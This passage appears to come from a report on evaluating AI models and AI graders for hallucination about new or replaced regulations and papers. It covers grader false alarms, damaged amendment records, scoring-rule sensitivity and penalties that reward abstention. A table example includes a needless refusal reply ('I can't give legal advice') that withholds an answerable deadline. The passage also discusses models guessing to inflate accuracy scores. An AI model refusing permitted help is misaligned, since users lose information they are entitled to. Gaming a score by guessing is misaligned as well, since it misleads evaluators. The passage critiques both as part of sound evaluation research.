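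Even the 75.9% probably understates the problem for post-cutoff documents, because GPT-5.1's cutoff is September 2024 and some of the 2024 papers came out before then. The model flagged 56.2% of the real papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025.

A later cutoff helps but does not solve the problem. GPT-5.4, whose training data runs to August 2025, still flagged 28.0% of the real papers from 2024.

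The two Claude models did much better, possibly because they had seen the papers. Kim and colleagues inferred a cutoff of October 2025 at the latest for Opus 4.7, but Anthropic gives January 2026, which would cover the whole supplement. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the models the titles of 150 real papers and asked who wrote them. Opus 4.7 answered correctly for only 29%, yet it accepted 84% of the papers it couldn't attribute as real. It therefore seems less inclined than GPT-5.1 to treat an unfamiliar paper as fake, although a model can have seen a paper without remembering who wrote it.

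### Reminding the grader of its cutoff

Kim and colleagues then reminded four models in the prompt that their training data has a cutoff, and instructed them to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer than the cutoff or if they could not recall it with confidence.

| Model | Real new papers flagged, before | After, among those still judged | "Uncertain" on new references, after | "Uncertain" on old references, before | After |
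|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1's 0.0% is weak evidence of a fix because it rests on very few verdicts. The model still judged only about 25 of the 448 references in the supplement, including the fabricated ones, and Qwen judged about one. GPT-5.1 also became uncertain about half of the older references, which it had judged before.

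Only Sonnet 4.6 abstained selectively. It left about half of the new references undecided but few of the old ones, and its false alarms fell by half. Selective abstention is the most useful pattern in a grader because a person has to check every reference the grader leaves undecided.

Sonnet's starting rate of 18.6% differs from the 12.0% in the earlier table because Kim and colleagues ran this test two months later. A hosted model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. For Opus 4.7, false alarms on the older papers rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September with the same prompt and settings. An evaluator should therefore have all the replies marked in one session, and keep them in case they need marking again.

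### Replaced standards and matched controls

A real document can be the wrong one to cite because a newer document has replaced it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether graders detect this, using internet standards called RFCs because the publisher's index records which RFC replaced which.

The researchers drew 48 cases from the index in which one document replaced another. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312 in August 2011 as the document on mobile networks and IPv6, a system of internet addresses. Each question gave a date and asked which document specified a subject on that date. Graders saw one faulty answer and three correct ones for each replacement.

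| Answer under review | Correct? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 6312, as of 1 October 2026 | No | Whether the grader notices the replacement |
| RFC 6342, as of the same date | Yes | Whether it objects to every answer |
| RFC 6312, as of a date before RFC 6342 existed | Yes | Whether it objects to old documents without comparing dates |
| An older RFC that a newer one updated but did not replace | Yes | Whether it objects to any document that has a newer one on the same subject |

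In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 faulty answers, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 control answers, which were correct for their earlier date. Without the controls, it would have looked like an excellent grader. When the prompt included two worked examples, it flagged 5 of the controls.

Graders also had to choose a reason for each objection from a fixed list, and they earned credit on a faulty answer only for the reason "replaced". Recording the reason matters most on correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never chose "replaced". If any objection had counted, it would have appeared to mistake the current standard for an outdated one in 40% of these answers.

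### What an incomplete record did

The graders always received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, with any sentence that revealed the replacement removed from the abstracts. In some runs they also received a line from an amendment record giving the status of the cited document. With a correct record, every grader caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, which is no better than a simple lookup in the record, since that would have caught all 48.

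Shah and colleagues then removed half of the links from the record at random, so for those 24 replacements the line listed the replaced document as "in force". They also tried the damaged record with a warning that it omitted some replacements. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each grader caught.

| Grader | Texts alone | Texts and damaged record | The same, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
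| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the damaged record than with no record. They passed nearly all the missed answers without objection. When Shah and colleagues later let graders report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 cases, and the others in three or fewer.

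The false statement "in force" was only part of the cause. With the line changed to "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini still caught only 6 faults and GPT-5.5 only 10. Trusting an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, so whoever supplies the record without a warning is partly to blame.

The warning restored most of the catches that three graders had lost, but it also brought back their false alarms. GPT-5.5 had wrongly reported 8 of the 48 updated standards as replaced when it had only the texts. The damaged record, which was correct about these standards, reduced these false alarms to zero, and the warning brought them back to 8. Gemini's went from 6 to zero and back to 6, and Claude's from 9 to 4 and then 7. The graders seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two in each case.

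The losses recurred when Shah and colleagues removed a second random half of the links, although 12 links were in both halves. With so few cases, the differences between graders are less certain than the decline in all four.

Regulations may be harder for graders than RFCs. A replacement RFC often repeats its predecessor's title and much of its abstract, and the graders seem to have relied on that resemblance. When the title had changed, Claude caught 7 of 15 replacements from the texts alone and Gemma caught 2. A grader could also mistake an amendment for a full replacement. The November HIPAA rule, for example, changes parts of the Privacy Rule and leaves the rest in force, so a grader that made this mistake would reject correct citations to the older text. The experiment covered only whole documents.

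### Gaps in official records

Shah and colleagues removed links at random, but real records tend to miss recent changes, the ones a post-cutoff test covers. For each text on its legislation website, the UK National Archives lists the changes not yet made. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, updating that list after new legislation typically takes four to eight weeks. The Archives aims to revise the text itself within three months of an amendment taking effect.

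An evaluator who consulted the list on 5 December 2026 could therefore miss changes made by legislation since about 10 October. The page for *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Schedule 15* (2026) shows "no known outstanding effects" beside a notice that revised texts may not be fully up to date. A grader given only the first statement would be in much the same position as one given "no replacement recorded".

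The EU also publishes consolidated texts of its acts, but EUR-Lex, its legal website, warns that these have no legal effect. The date at the top of each text is when the latest amendment it includes starts to apply, so the text may not include every change published by then. EUR-Lex's *Consolidation methodology* excludes some acts from consolidation by default, typically those on the day-to-day management of agricultural matters.

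### Checking answers against the official text

These results suggest a procedure in which the grader does as little as possible from memory.

Before testing begins, the evaluator saves the official file and records its download date, so that anyone can later check the passage recorded for each gold answer. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, did something similar for 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about rumors on Japanese social media. They fixed the date on which each claim had to be true, limited the evidence to 1,397 approved web domains, and recorded the page and passage behind each verdict. Two more people then relabeled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The work cost about $7.50 a claim, which would be affordable for a set of 40 probes.

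**The grader needs the exact passage from the right version of the regulation**, because models often fail to notice a wrong version. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions about Bangladeshi customs rules. In one task the prompt asserted a superseded version of a rule, and accuracy reached only 26.7%.

The grader's questions should also be narrow. Sobhani and colleagues had three graders answer yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it gave the required date, and a program turned the majority's answers into a score. If the gold answer contained one date, a reply with the wrong date scored zero, even if the rest was sensible. Experts who marked the same replies agreed with the result 94.21% of the time on average. Using three graders would not be enough by itself. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*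 (2026) points out that averaging cannot remove an error that the graders share. For example, three models that all remember the 60-day limit could grade by it instead of by the official text.

For the HIPAA probe, the grader's prompt might read:

> The passage below comes from a rule published on 19 November 2026, which you may not have seen. Answer using only the passage and the reply.
>
> 1. What total limit, in days, does the reply give for the new rule? Write "none" if it gives no figure.
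> 2. Does the reply state that its writer does not know the new rule?
> 3. Does the reply state that the new rule does not exist?
> 4. List every other claim the reply makes about the new rule. For each, does the passage support it, contradict it or do neither?
> 5. List every document the reply cites.

A program can then mark 45 as correct, 60 as stale and any other figure as a fabrication. The grader only has to find the figure in the reply, so what it learned about the limit in training matters much less. This also avoids searching the reply for the gold answer's exact wording, which can give different results from graders, as a test on Indian financial regulation shows.

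The evaluator should test the grading prompt on a few invented replies before using it on real ones, and should include a correct reply that contradicts the old rule. If the grader rejects that reply, it is relying on what it learned in training.

A program should check each document number in the reply against the official journal, and the evaluator should then check that the document concerns the right subject. A missing entry in some other database is weak evidence that a citation is fake. When Kim and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool, the model flagged 43.1% of real papers as fake, because it tended to reject a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Databases can also take weeks or months to add new papers. If the official journal doesn't publish that kind of document, such as a guidance letter, the citation should count as unverifiable.

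Test designers should establish whether a provision was in force on the as-of date before grading, and record this with the gold answer. A program can do part of this check. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used hashes to compare the version of each Thai section in force on the date of a court decision with the current one. A hash is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. If the hash has changed, someone should read the new version, though the only change may be a corrected comma. For UK law, *Limitations* explains that the data available to programs lists known changes that the text does not yet include.

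A program will still miss amendments that nobody has recorded, so someone has to read the official journal from the record's last update to the as-of date. Searching it for the word "repealed" would miss some changes. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a benchmark on how legal acts affect one another, includes later acts that displace earlier ones without mentioning a repeal, for instance by setting new tax brackets. It also includes corrections to published texts and extensions of rules that were due to expire.

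A person should check a sample of the grader's decisions, with more rejected replies than accepted ones, since most of the errors are likely to be among the rejections. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, a language-model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. About 28% of its rejections were mistakes, compared with about 1.4% of its acceptances. In a post-cutoff test, an evaluator should first check the rejected replies that match the new rule, then the accepted ones that match the old rule.

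## One set of answers, several rankings: Indian financial regulation

An evaluator can have a program, rather than a language model, compare each reply with the gold answer. This avoids errors caused by a grader model's outdated knowledge of the law, but the program can reject a right answer because of its wording. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Scoring the same replies in three ways produced three different rankings of the models.

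The question set, IndiaFinBench, draws on 34 documents from the Securities and Exchange Board of India and the Reserve Bank of India. It has 174 questions about what a rule requires, 92 that call for arithmetic, and 78 about dates or which version of a rule was in force. The other 62 show two passages and ask whether they contradict each other. Each model received the relevant passage with the question and was told to use nothing else, so the test mainly measures reading comprehension.

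### Three ways to mark a reply

Under exact matching, a reply earns the point only if its text is identical to the gold answer. Pall's example is a dividend of "Rs. 19,000 crore" (190 billion rupees). A model that replies "19,000 crore" gives the right amount but scores zero because "Rs." is missing.

Pall's own program is more forgiving and, going by Pall's description, should accept that reply. It applies up to four tests and marks a reply correct if it passes any of them:

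1. The texts are the same once the program ignores capital letters and punctuation.
2. The words are similar enough, scoring at least 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The texts contain the same set of numbers.
4. For contradiction questions, the reply begins with the right "yes" or "no".

"19,000 crore" passes the second and third tests. "Rs. 190 billion" is the same amount but would fail every test. "50%" would also fail every test if the gold answer were "fifty per cent". Pall found mismatches of this last kind among the replies.

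The similarity test can also accept wrong answers. One part of its formula takes the words that appear in both texts and compares them with the whole reply. If the gold answer is "45 days" and the reply is "60 days", the shared word "days" has four characters and the reply has seven. The similarity is 2 × 4/(4 + 7) = 0.73, just above the threshold. A program built to this description would therefore mark the stale answer to the HIPAA question as correct. Comparing only the figures, as in the HIPAA grading procedure, avoids this error.

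Pall's second marking method used phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to the twelve under test, as the grader. Pall gave it the gold answer and told it to ignore formatting, extra working and rounding within 1%, but to reject a wrong number, date or threshold. It reviewed every reply except those to the contradiction questions, which were still marked by yes/no matching.

The third way, a combined rule, counts a reply as correct if either the program or the grader accepts it. Evaluators apply this rule, perhaps without noticing, when they send the grader only the replies the program rejected. This second check can raise a model's score but never lower it.

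### What changed when only the marking changed

Accuracy ranged from 75.12% to 89.66% under matching, from 87.19% to 94.83% under the grader, and from 94.09% to 98.03% under the combined rule. The table shows six of the twelve models, with ranks in brackets. Tied models share a rank and no rank is skipped after a tie, so last place is 11th under the grader and 8th under the combined rule.

| Model | Matching | Grader | Combined rule |
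|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.66% (1st) | 89.66% (9th) | 96.55% (5th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.74% (3rd) | 88.67% (10th) | 98.03% (joint 1st) |
| Kimi K2 | 81.53% (5th) | 93.35% (5th) | 97.78% (2nd) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.82% (6th) | 87.19% (11th) | 94.09% (8th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.11% (10th) | 94.83% (1st) | 96.55% (5th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.12% (12th) | 92.36% (7th) | 98.03% (joint 1st) |

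A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the rankings from matching and from the grader was −0.273, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.39). With only twelve models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4. The two rankings could be weakly similar, but they are unlikely to agree closely.

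Ranks also exaggerate small differences. When the grader scores the replies, eight models fall within ten questions of each other, so a model can drop several places because of a few replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of almost 19 points is much too large to explain this way.

DeepSeek rose from last to joint first because the combined rule lets the grader overturn the program's failures but not its passes. Outside the contradiction questions, the program failed 99 of DeepSeek's replies, and the grader accepted 93 of them. Under the grader alone, DeepSeek ranked seventh, because the grader also rejected some replies that the program had accepted.

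Some of those 93 rescued replies may be wrong. Pall personally checked 174 replies on which phi4-mini disagreed with a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and agreed with phi4-mini on only 43.1%. The 174 included ten DeepSeek replies that phi4-mini had accepted, and Pall judged seven of them wrong. Gemini also made mistakes. It once accepted a reply that gave Rs. 19,000 crore when the gold answer was Rs. 33,000 crore, though the reply's working was sound until the end.

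The grader's instructions also affected the ranking. Pall tried two stricter limits on rounding, and seven of the 12 models moved by four ranks or more across the three versions. Eleven of the 12 scored higher with no rounding allowed than with the 1% allowance. A stricter rule should never produce more correct answers, so the higher scores probably came from the changed wording of the grader's instructions rather than from rounding errors.

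DeepSeek's last place under matching was also unstable. When Pall reran 11 of the models with a uniform limit on reply length, DeepSeek rose from 75.12% to 85.71%, moving into second place. Several of its replies were shorter. One, for example, was just "fifteen crore rupees" instead of a full sentence followed by the answer. Pall could not determine whether the model's host had changed something or the earlier run had cut off stored replies.

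Reply length, the most obvious explanation for the disagreement between program and grader, did not predict whether the grader would overturn a failure once Pall adjusted for the type of question and the model. Pall gives no figures for this test. Adjusting for the model also removes differences in average length between models, which are the ones that would reorder a ranking. Length therefore remains a possible but unproven cause of DeepSeek's low score.

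Scoring can also distort comparisons between prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent effect of rewording a prompt came from scoring methods such as rigid answer matching. An evaluator who compares several wordings of a probe should rule out a scoring effect before concluding that the wording changed the model's recall or its hallucinations.

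### Questions that separate no models

If *k* of the twelve models answer a question correctly, the question separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 pairs of models. That is 36 pairs when six models are correct, 11 when eleven are, and 0 when all twelve or none are.

Under matching, 148 of the 406 questions (36.5%) did not separate any two models, because all twelve models got 143 of them right and all twelve got the other five wrong. The 134 questions that between four and nine models got right accounted for 68.9% of all separations. A gap of a few points between two models therefore rests on much less evidence than 406 questions would suggest. The contradiction questions were especially weak, because the answer to 53 of the 62 was "no". Always answering "no" would score 85.5%, which is higher than the scores of two of the models.

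Evaluators should not simply delete such questions from a post-cutoff test. In a closed-book test on a new rule, *k* should be close to zero for every probe. But if seven models abstain and five invent a deadline, the probe separates 7 × 5 = 35 pairs of models by abstention. If all twelve give the stale answer, the probe separates no pairs but still reveals a serious fault.

If every model gets a question wrong even when given the passage, the evaluator should first check whether the gold answer is correct.

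### What supplying the passage adds

IndiaFinBench supplies a passage with its questions, and a post-cutoff test can do the same in a second run. The evaluator asks each question once closed-book and once with the official text attached, in separate conversations.

| With the passage | Closed-book | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Abstention or wrong answer | The model can read the rule but does not know it |
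| Right | Right | A lucky guess, or the rule was in the training data |
| Wrong | Abstention or wrong answer | An unclear question, a bad gold answer or misreading |
| Wrong | Right | A marking error, or a lucky guess the first time |

A hallucination test needs the cases in the first row. A right answer with the passage shows that the question is answerable and that the model understands it, so the model failed closed-book because it didn't know the answer. The evaluator can then check whether the model admitted not knowing. Without the second run, the evaluator couldn't distinguish a model that misunderstands the term "extension" from one that has never seen the HIPAA rule.

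People can do a similar check before any model sees the questions. A second annotator answered 180 IndiaFinBench questions from the passages, without seeing the gold answers, and matched the gold answers on 86.1% of them. Some of the mismatches were only differences in format.

Pall ran no closed-book version, so the results do not show how much the models already knew. Models were told to use only the passage, but they could still draw on memory, and a right answer about a regulation from 2015 might come from either source. The test is more informative for newer documents. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI issues Directions on Prudential Norms on Declaration of Dividend* (2026) announced new limits on bank dividends on 10 March 2026, after all twelve models had come out. A model could answer the set's questions on these rules only by reading the passage or guessing.

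The dividend rules also show how a passage settles which version a question is about. They base the dividend limit on a bank's adjusted profit. The January draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Small Finance Banks* (2026), subtracted all of a bank's net bad loans from its profit, while the final rule subtracts half. For a bank with a profit of Rs. 17,000 crore and net bad loans of Rs. 6,500 crore, adjusted profit is Rs. 10,500 crore under the draft and Rs. 13,750 crore under the final rule. A later model that had learned the draft and answered Rs. 10,500 crore with the final text attached would have ignored the passage.

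The supplied-passage run is reliable only if its answers are marked correctly. Given the passage, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.9% on the arithmetic questions under matching, yet it had the highest overall accuracy under the grader. An evaluator who relied on matching might conclude that the model had misread half the passages, and discard good probes.

### Separate marks for legal warrant

Each of Pall's rules gives a reply a single verdict. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose marking several properties separately. They say a legal claim has warrant if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the case, is current on the relevant date and has the legal force the reply attributes to it. Annotators check only claims that could change what a user does.

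Each claim gets one of seven labels describing how its source supports it. The examples in the table use the fictional Norland regulation, whose section 14 gives importers 21 days to report a mislabeled batch of shellfish.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The source states the claim, and its conditions are met | "Importers have 21 days", citing section 14 |
| Inferential support | The claim follows from the source by a legal step, such as applying a definition | "A restaurant that buys oysters abroad has 21 days", citing section 14 and the definition of "importer" |
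| Partial support | The source supports only a narrower claim | "All shellfish sellers have 21 days", citing section 14 |
| Contradiction | The source shows that the claim is false | "Importers have 15 days", citing section 14 |
| No address | The source is on the topic but silent on the claim | "Late reports bring a fine", citing section 14, which mentions no penalty |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply, for instance because of its date or country | "Importers have 10 days", citing the old regulation for a December 2026 batch |
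| Unsettled | Valid sources conflict, or none decides the point | "The 21 days start on delivery", when courts disagree |

An outdated answer that cites the old rule is "out of scope", while an answer that cites the new rule but invents a figure is a "contradiction". An answer that cites an invented source fails a separate check that the source exists.

Another mark covers the response as a whole. Depending on the question, the response should answer, narrow its answer to what the source supports, ask for a missing fact, warn of a risk, correct a false premise, abstain, or do several of these.

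In one of their examples, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is usually 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. The replies here are paraphrases.

| Reply | Source exists | Source on topic | Sentence supported | Full warrant | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, 30 days, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)." | Pass | Pass | Partly | Fail | Fail |
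| "I can't give legal advice. The federal appeal rules set the deadline, so ask a lawyer." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Usually 30 days, but 60 here under Rule 4(a)(1)(B), because a federal agency is a party." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The separate marks show that only the confident error contains an unwarranted claim, which could lead the person to give up on day 31 with a month still left. The refusal fails because it leaves out a rule the model could have stated. Abstaining would be right for a rule published after the training cutoff, but nothing in this reply suggests that the model lacks the answer.

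Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose weighting errors by the harm they could do. If a wrong deadline has a weight of 3 and a background statement a weight of 1, a reply with one wrong deadline and three correct background statements has a weighted error of 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 50%, compared with 25% if every claim counts equally. A refusal with one true background statement has an error of zero either way, so the weighted error should be reported with the response mark.

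So far, only a small demonstration supports the proposal. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote all 18 replies themselves, three for each of six questions, so the demonstration shows that annotators can apply the labels but not how often real models fail. They estimate that 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work. At that rate, 40 probes would take 20 to 40 hours, and replies from further models would also need labeling.

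### One score or several

A single headline score has advantages. When someone chooses a model for a compliance team, a score calculated by a rule fixed in advance makes the choice explicit. With six marks to choose from, every developer can advertise the one on which its model does best. Separate marks are also noisier when each depends on only a few replies.

The case against a single score is that it hides the choice of scoring method. Pall points out that matching is the right measure for a company whose software reads replies in a fixed format, because a correct answer in the wrong format would fail there, but that the same score is misleading when a person reads the reply. Taranukhin and Shwartz add that separate marks show developers what to fix and make it less tempting to raise a score by adding citations or polished disclaimers.

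Some separate marks take little work to assign. *BFSI-Bench*, a set of 190 questions on India's banking, finance and insurance rules, compares each reply with short facts drawn from official sources. For the HIPAA probe, these facts could be the 15-day limit, the 30-day extension and the written explanation.

It seems better to record correct answers, abstentions, stale answers, fabrications and denials separately, and to calculate any headline score from those counts by a published rule that includes any penalty for errors. Readers who disagree with the rule can then recalculate the ranking from the counts, which they couldn't recover from a single percentage.

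## Scoring rules that make abstention pay

A headline score needs to penalize wrong answers. Most tests don't, because they give zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rewards guessing and helps to explain why hallucination persists after so much work on reducing it. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment with four leading models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

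### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a model that has never seen the November HIPAA rule has a one-in-five chance of guessing the 45-day limit. If a correct answer scores 1 and any other reply, including an abstention, scores 0, a guess scores 0.2 points on average. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses a deadline would score about 20 points more than one that always abstains.

If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a model's best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be correct. Some reply to the question is correct, so at least one candidate must have a probability above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores higher in expectation for any beliefs the model might have about the answer.

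They also give a real case, from a set of 4,326 short factual questions called SimpleQA. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Its lead seems to have come from guessing. With a prompt that ruled out abstaining, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

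Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. Its graders score replies out of 10. A reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some problems, which can include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

The point about scoring is arithmetic and hard to dispute, but the claim that scoring makes hallucination persist is less certain. It depends on how much developers choose and train their models by these scores, and the evidence for it is the list of tests rather than an experiment that trained one model under each scoring rule.

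### Deriving the penalty

The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. Solving for *k* gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the penalty for any threshold an evaluator wants.

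| Penalty *k* | Threshold *t* | Expected score, 20% chance of being right | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.50 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.20 | −1.00 | +0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −3.00 | −1.50 | +0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −7.00 | −4.00 | +0.50 |

With a penalty of 0 for wrong answers, the score is ordinary accuracy. Anthropic's "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 used a penalty of 1. The public Omniscience Index also subtracts wrong answers, and one test of retrieval products uses a penalty of 4.

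The zero in the table is a problem for yes/no questions. At *k* = 1, a model that flips a coin gains a point as often as it loses one, so on average it scores the same as a model that abstains. On 40 yes/no probes, it would finish with a positive score about 44% of the time and so beat a model that abstained on all 40. With a penalty of 3, it would lose about 40 points. An evaluator who wants to use *k* = 1 should ask for figures instead, because guessing a deadline with a one-in-five chance of being right already loses 0.6 points on average.

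The choice of *k* can also change which model scores higher. On the German statute questions, ChatGPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 3.7 at *k* = 1. But it gave 69 wrong outcomes to Claude's 65, so each extra point of penalty lowers its score by four points more than Claude's. Their scores are equal at *k* = 4.5, and at *k* = 9 Claude leads by −557 to −575. The evaluator should therefore fix the penalty before seeing any replies, or publish the results at several penalties.

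Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. Similarly, a wrong filing deadline should carry a higher penalty than a wrong publication date. But the harm depends on who is asking and why, so any single penalty will be somewhat arbitrary.

A test that penalizes wrong answers still needs answerable controls. Suppose three systems take a test with 40 post-cutoff probes and 40 controls. The first abstains on every probe and gets 36 controls right and 4 wrong. The second does equally well on the controls but guesses on every probe and gets 8 right. The third abstains on everything.

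| System | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers controls, abstains on probes | 36 | 32 | 24 | 0 |
| Answers controls, guesses on probes | 44 | 8 | −64 | −280 |
| Abstains on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the guesser scores highest. With a penalty of 1 or 3, the careful system scores highest, as it should. At *k* = 9, it only ties with the system that never answers, because it is right on exactly 90% of the controls, which is the break-even point. A severe penalty can therefore hide the difference between a useful system and one that never answers, so evaluations should report coverage on the controls beside the score.

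### The same rule on other scales

The *Nature* version of the rule has no negative marks. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. When *t* is 0.75, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

To convert one set of marks into the other, subtract *t* from each and divide by 1 − *t*:

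- correct: (1 − *t*)/(1 − *t*) = 1
- abstention: (*t* − *t*)/(1 − *t*) = 0
- wrong: (0 − *t*)/(1 − *t*) = −*k*

Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the scores, so both versions rank systems identically. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use another equivalent set of marks. At a threshold of 0.75 the three look like this:

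| Version | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Reward for abstaining (*Nature*) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 |

The scale still affects how large a difference looks. At *t* = 0.9, a lead of 0.5 points per question on the penalty scale is only 0.05 on the *Nature* scale. A system that always abstains scores 0 on the penalty scale and 0.9 on the *Nature* scale, so a *Nature* score of 0.85 is worse than always abstaining, though it may sound good.

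The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a confidence threshold of *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. If a test copies the penalty of 2, answering will score better on average than abstaining once confidence exceeds about 67%, instead of the intended 75%.

### Four leading models under a stated rule

Examiners have long subtracted marks for wrong answers, and students know the rule before they start. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. Tests of language models have mostly applied such penalties only when scoring, so the models could not adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the prompt, and call questions that do this "open rubric".

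The *Nature* study tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the SimpleQA questions in February 2026. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also stated the reward for abstaining, at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0, it instead included an instruction never to abstain.

They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. In each table cell, the first number is the average score without this check and the second is the score with it.

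| Model | Rule not stated, *k* = 0 | Rule not stated, *k* = 1 | Rule stated, *k* = 0 | Rule stated, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

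The check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every score, including those at the higher penalties. The improvement at *k* = 0, however, did not come from abstaining, because there the researchers replaced the agreement check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers.

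Even without the check, stating the penalty at *k* = 1 raised all four models' scores. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from being told never to abstain, rising from 37% to 46% correct. Its scores when the rule was unstated imply that it had left about a third of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% or less for the other three models, and so that its accuracy had reflected its caution as well as its knowledge.

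The scores at the higher thresholds were much worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints them on the penalty scale, where a model that always abstains scores 0. Each score implies an upper limit on the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

| Model | Score at *t* = 0.75 | Highest possible accuracy when answering | Score at *t* = 0.9 | Highest possible accuracy when answering |
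|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | 74% | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | 67% | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | 71% | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | 70% | −1.01 | 80% |

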